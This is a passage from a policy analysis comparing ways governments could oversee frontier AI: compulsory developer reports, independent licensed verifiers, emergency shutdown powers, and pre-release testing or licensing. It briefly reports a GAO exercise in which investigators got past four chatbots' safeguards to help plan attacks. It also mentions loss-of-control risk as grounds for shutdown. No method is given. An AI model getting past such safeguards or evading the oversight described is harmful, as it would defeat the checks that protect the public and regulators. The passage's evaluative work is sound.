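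Their scheme was voluntary, and they warned that compulsory or repeated requests might reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. This concern is more serious now than it was in 2023, because by 2027 a large developer will have to report to three states and the European Commission, each with its own forms and deadlines. A common form would eliminate the duplication, but it wouldn't stop lawyers from removing every sentence the law doesn't require.

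Others support compulsory reports as a first step. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed SB 53 because it would "help us all have better data about these systems", Fortune (2025) reported. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, see SB 53 as a possible blueprint for other governments, including a future Congress. They contrast it with SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required shutdown capabilities and made cloud computing companies check their customers' identities.

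In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put transparency first among seven areas for action. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the harm, so they look for measures that would be worth having even if the worst risks never appeared. They also want to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Reporting duties fit these aims well because they don't stop anyone from building AI, and a government can repeal them later.

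None of these people argues that a government should rely on reports alone. Mulani and Whittlestone also wanted access to models, and Fist and colleagues would strengthen the government's own expertise. Their case is about what to do first. For the attack entry, it is sound on the pathway and the review date but weakest on likelihood.

### The Carnegie report and "trust but verify"

The second position is to keep the reports and add people to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, states this position most fully. The title phrase comes from Bommasani and colleagues.

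According to the Carnegie report, a government that regulates early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for evidence may act too late. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence in the meantime. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the results, while public bodies test the companies' claims. Officials can change what they ask for as they learn more, without first writing a complete safety code.

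That division of labour is attractive, but the second half barely exists in California because the state does not require audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state will need stronger arrangements for evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that can fully automate its own development. They also identify early choices that will shape the system for years, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

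Independent verifiers will be hard to find. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and another to Cal OES, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Those moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't weaken the report's argument. A verifier may be checking the claims of a company they hope to work for the following year.

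Some of the companies also support verification. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei backed legislation with risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK.

### What California proposed in November

California's proposals of 18 November would supply much of the missing half. They come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from Cal OES and four outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself and that companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

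Several of the proposals would directly improve a register:

- The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill.
- The verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and have sufficient access to the models.
- They would give regulators their findings without redactions.
- Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.
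- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

A verifier with continuing access could check the models, capabilities and safeguards fields of the attack entry. It might also see logs that the company had reported nothing from. The extra whistleblower protection would also help, because contractors often run tests and former employees have less to lose by speaking than current ones.

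The proposals also address who chooses the verifier. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. This would remove much of the pressure, although a small group of auditors would still work with the same few companies every year.

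Newsom has signed two laws that prepare for such a system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. He ordered agencies to speed up both. But the registry will achieve little until a law requires frontier developers to use the auditors, and the November recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

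The shutdown power could also produce evidence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials could halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Cal OES would have to investigate after every shutdown, which would give it its own account of the worst cases, and update its safety guidance. But officials should rarely need this power, and most of the attacks of 2026 would probably not have justified using it.

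### Testing or licensing first

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie wants Britain to require tests before a company releases a powerful model there, and to create a regulator that can act on the results. He compares AISI to a very good fire alarm in a building with no sprinklers or fire exits. AISI can warn a company or a minister about a danger but can't make either respond.

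His best argument is that voluntary testing could fail just when a government most needed it. Companies cooperate with AISI partly because it gives them a useful service for free. As models become more dangerous, however, a warning from AISI might later help someone sue the company for negligence, so companies would have more reason to withhold their models from it.

One objection is that companies would be less open with AISI if a regulator could use its findings against them. Ritchie would therefore keep the two bodies apart and strictly limit what they share. That might preserve companies' trust, but it would make a register harder to compile, because a register needs the findings of both. The government could let a separate register team see everything, provided it passed nothing to the regulator's enforcement staff.

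The government defends voluntary access on the grounds that it works. Narayan has said that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A strict law might lead some companies to release their models in Britain late or not at all. Ritchie replies that the power to refuse a model would improve Britain's bargaining position, but he concedes that a British ban would not keep out a pandemic that someone started elsewhere with the same model.

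The Commons committee takes a similar view to Ritchie's. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee would also require companies to report incidents and near misses, so its plan would put reports and tests under one law.

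*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) compares AI with medicines, which companies must put through clinical trials under US Food and Drug Administration rules. It argues that a government review isn't meaningful oversight if a bad result has no consequences. A register doesn't strictly need consequences, because a bad result is informative even if the model goes on sale. But a company that faces none may not bother to give reviewers the best version of its model or enough time to test it.

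Barnett would intervene earlier still, by letting governments prohibit training above a compute limit. His reason is that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other governments can't verify that every copy is gone. Governments would have to track chip production, move large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict some research, all under international inspection. That goes well beyond licensing, and few governments would do it for the sake of a register. But the monitoring would establish whether a company has a large model it has not declared, which reports leave open.

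The government can test products that are already public without waiting for any of this. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots in less than 12 hours of testing each.

### What each design would cost

| Design | Cost to the government | Cost to developers | Main danger |
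|---|---|---|---|
| Reports as the main source | A small expert team and secure storage | Writing reports, often several versions of the same one | Companies look less hard for problems they would have to report |
| Reports plus verification | Licensing and supervising the verifiers | Verifiers' fees, staff time and access to models and logs | Verifiers depend on the goodwill of the companies they check |
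| Testing or licensing first | Laboratories, scarce specialists and a regulator able to defend its decisions in court | Delayed releases, and access to unreleased models | A slow or mistaken regulator, or one that favours established companies |

Developers would bear much of the direct cost of verification. California's experts suggest adding a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, so a company that can choose how much auditing to buy might buy less. This would matter less if the state set the amount of testing.

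Under licensing, an official can wrongly refuse a licence and deprive people of a useful model, a problem the other two designs mostly avoid. An official who makes a mistake in a register can correct the entry the next day, but the correction doesn't help people harmed by a model that a licensing body would have stopped.

All three designs concentrate on developers, but two of the hardest fields in the attack entry depend on evidence from victims. Britain may get some of that evidence through a different law. Tech.eu reports that the government is considering whether to strengthen parts of its cyber security and resilience legislation to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks. If the government also required these organisations to report whether an AI agent appeared to be responsible for an attack, the register would have a second list of incidents to compare with the developers'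 own.
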